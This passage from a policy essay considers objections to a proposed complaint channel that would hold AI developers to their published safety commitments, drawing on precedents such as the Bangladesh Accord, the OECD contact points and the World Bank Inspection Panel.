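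Access to evidence and the power to interpret the promise are the hardest of these to add later, because by then companies will know which cases they stand to lose.

### Would companies promise less?

A company that can face a complaint over every commitment it publishes has reason to publish fewer. Its lawyers would replace "we will test" with "we aim to test", and the public might end up with fewer and weaker commitments than it has now.

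The Bangladesh Accord partly supports this objection. Gap and Walmart declined to sign and helped found a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to arbitration. A strict AI channel could split developers in the same way. But more than 200 brands accepted arbitration under the Accord, so a strict agreement can still attract many companies when they are under enough pressure.

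Developers weaken their promises even without a complaint channel, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A promise that a company drops once it becomes hard to keep is of little use to the people who rely on it. A channel could sensibly begin with a few promises that companies already say they keep, such as publishing a report with each major model. A company would be embarrassed to withdraw one of these just because someone could now check it.

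### Would a weak channel make weak promises look good?

A complaint office makes a promise look more serious, even if the office achieves little, so legislators might decide they need not act. The World Bank's critics and reviewers both describe a similar effect. The Task Force lists support for the Bank's reputation and legal immunity among the complaint bodies' benefits, and the two advocates in TriplePundit say development banks would have no legitimate claim to immunity without such bodies.

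AI developers do not have that immunity, and governments should not offer them protection from lawsuits in return for joining a voluntary channel. If they did, people harmed by AI could end up with a right to complain instead of a right to sue.

It is harder to tell whether a channel delays legislation. NCPs began hearing complaints in 2000, and European countries passed the first due diligence laws in 2017. NCPs may have had nothing to do with the 17-year gap, and the later laws borrowed much of their content from the Guidelines. A channel could also produce evidence for legislators. If it published every refusal to answer and every ignored finding, a government would have a record of where voluntary promises had failed. The body should therefore publish its failures as prominently as its agreements.

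### Could AI-written complaints swamp it?

Anyone can now use AI to write a long, plausible complaint in minutes. NCPs have named AI-generated complaints as a training priority, though the OECD does not say how many of the complaints they received in 2025 were AI-generated. A channel for complaints about AI companies would attract heavy AI users, so it would probably receive more AI-generated complaints than NCPs do.

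The Inspection Panel similarly warned that easier access could flood it with cases that the Bank's management now handles. The Task Force disagreed, noting that management's own complaint service already deals with hundreds of cases a year and that many people are willing to use it. This is somewhat reassuring, but those complaints came from people affected by particular projects and took effort to write.

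Meta's Oversight Board handles a huge number of appeals by choosing a handful. An AI body could do better, because many people would complain about the same act. If 5,000 users object that a developer published no report on a new model, the body needs to decide only once. A form with fields for the promise, the date and the evidence would let staff group such complaints quickly. A fee would also reduce the number of complaints, but it would deter poor complainants more than it would deter companies' rivals.

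AI can help complainants too, particularly people without a lawyer. The Bulgarian NCP put an AI assistant on its website in December 2025 to answer users' questions. The body should judge complaints by their evidence, whether a person or an AI drafted them, and reject any that cite nonexistent documents.

### Would governments protect their own developers?

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, whose government treats them as important to its competition with China. That government could keep its NCP from making findings, tell its AI institute not to share test results, or declare the evidence secret. The British government has also been reluctant to upset Washington over AI. This is a strong objection to placing the channel in any government-run body.

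A channel set up in the companies' own agreement would be harder for the US government to block. Arbitrators in London or Singapore could hear a case without the White House's permission, and a court would enforce their award like any other commercial one. But the companies would have to agree to this first, and they depend on their governments for contracts, chip exports and permission to build data centres. A government that disliked the channel could discourage them from joining without passing a law.

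The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but a Chinese company is unlikely to give test results to a body that it believes American companies or governments control. American companies would have the same worry about Chinese control. A panel could still check whether each company had published what it promised, since that requires no confidential information.
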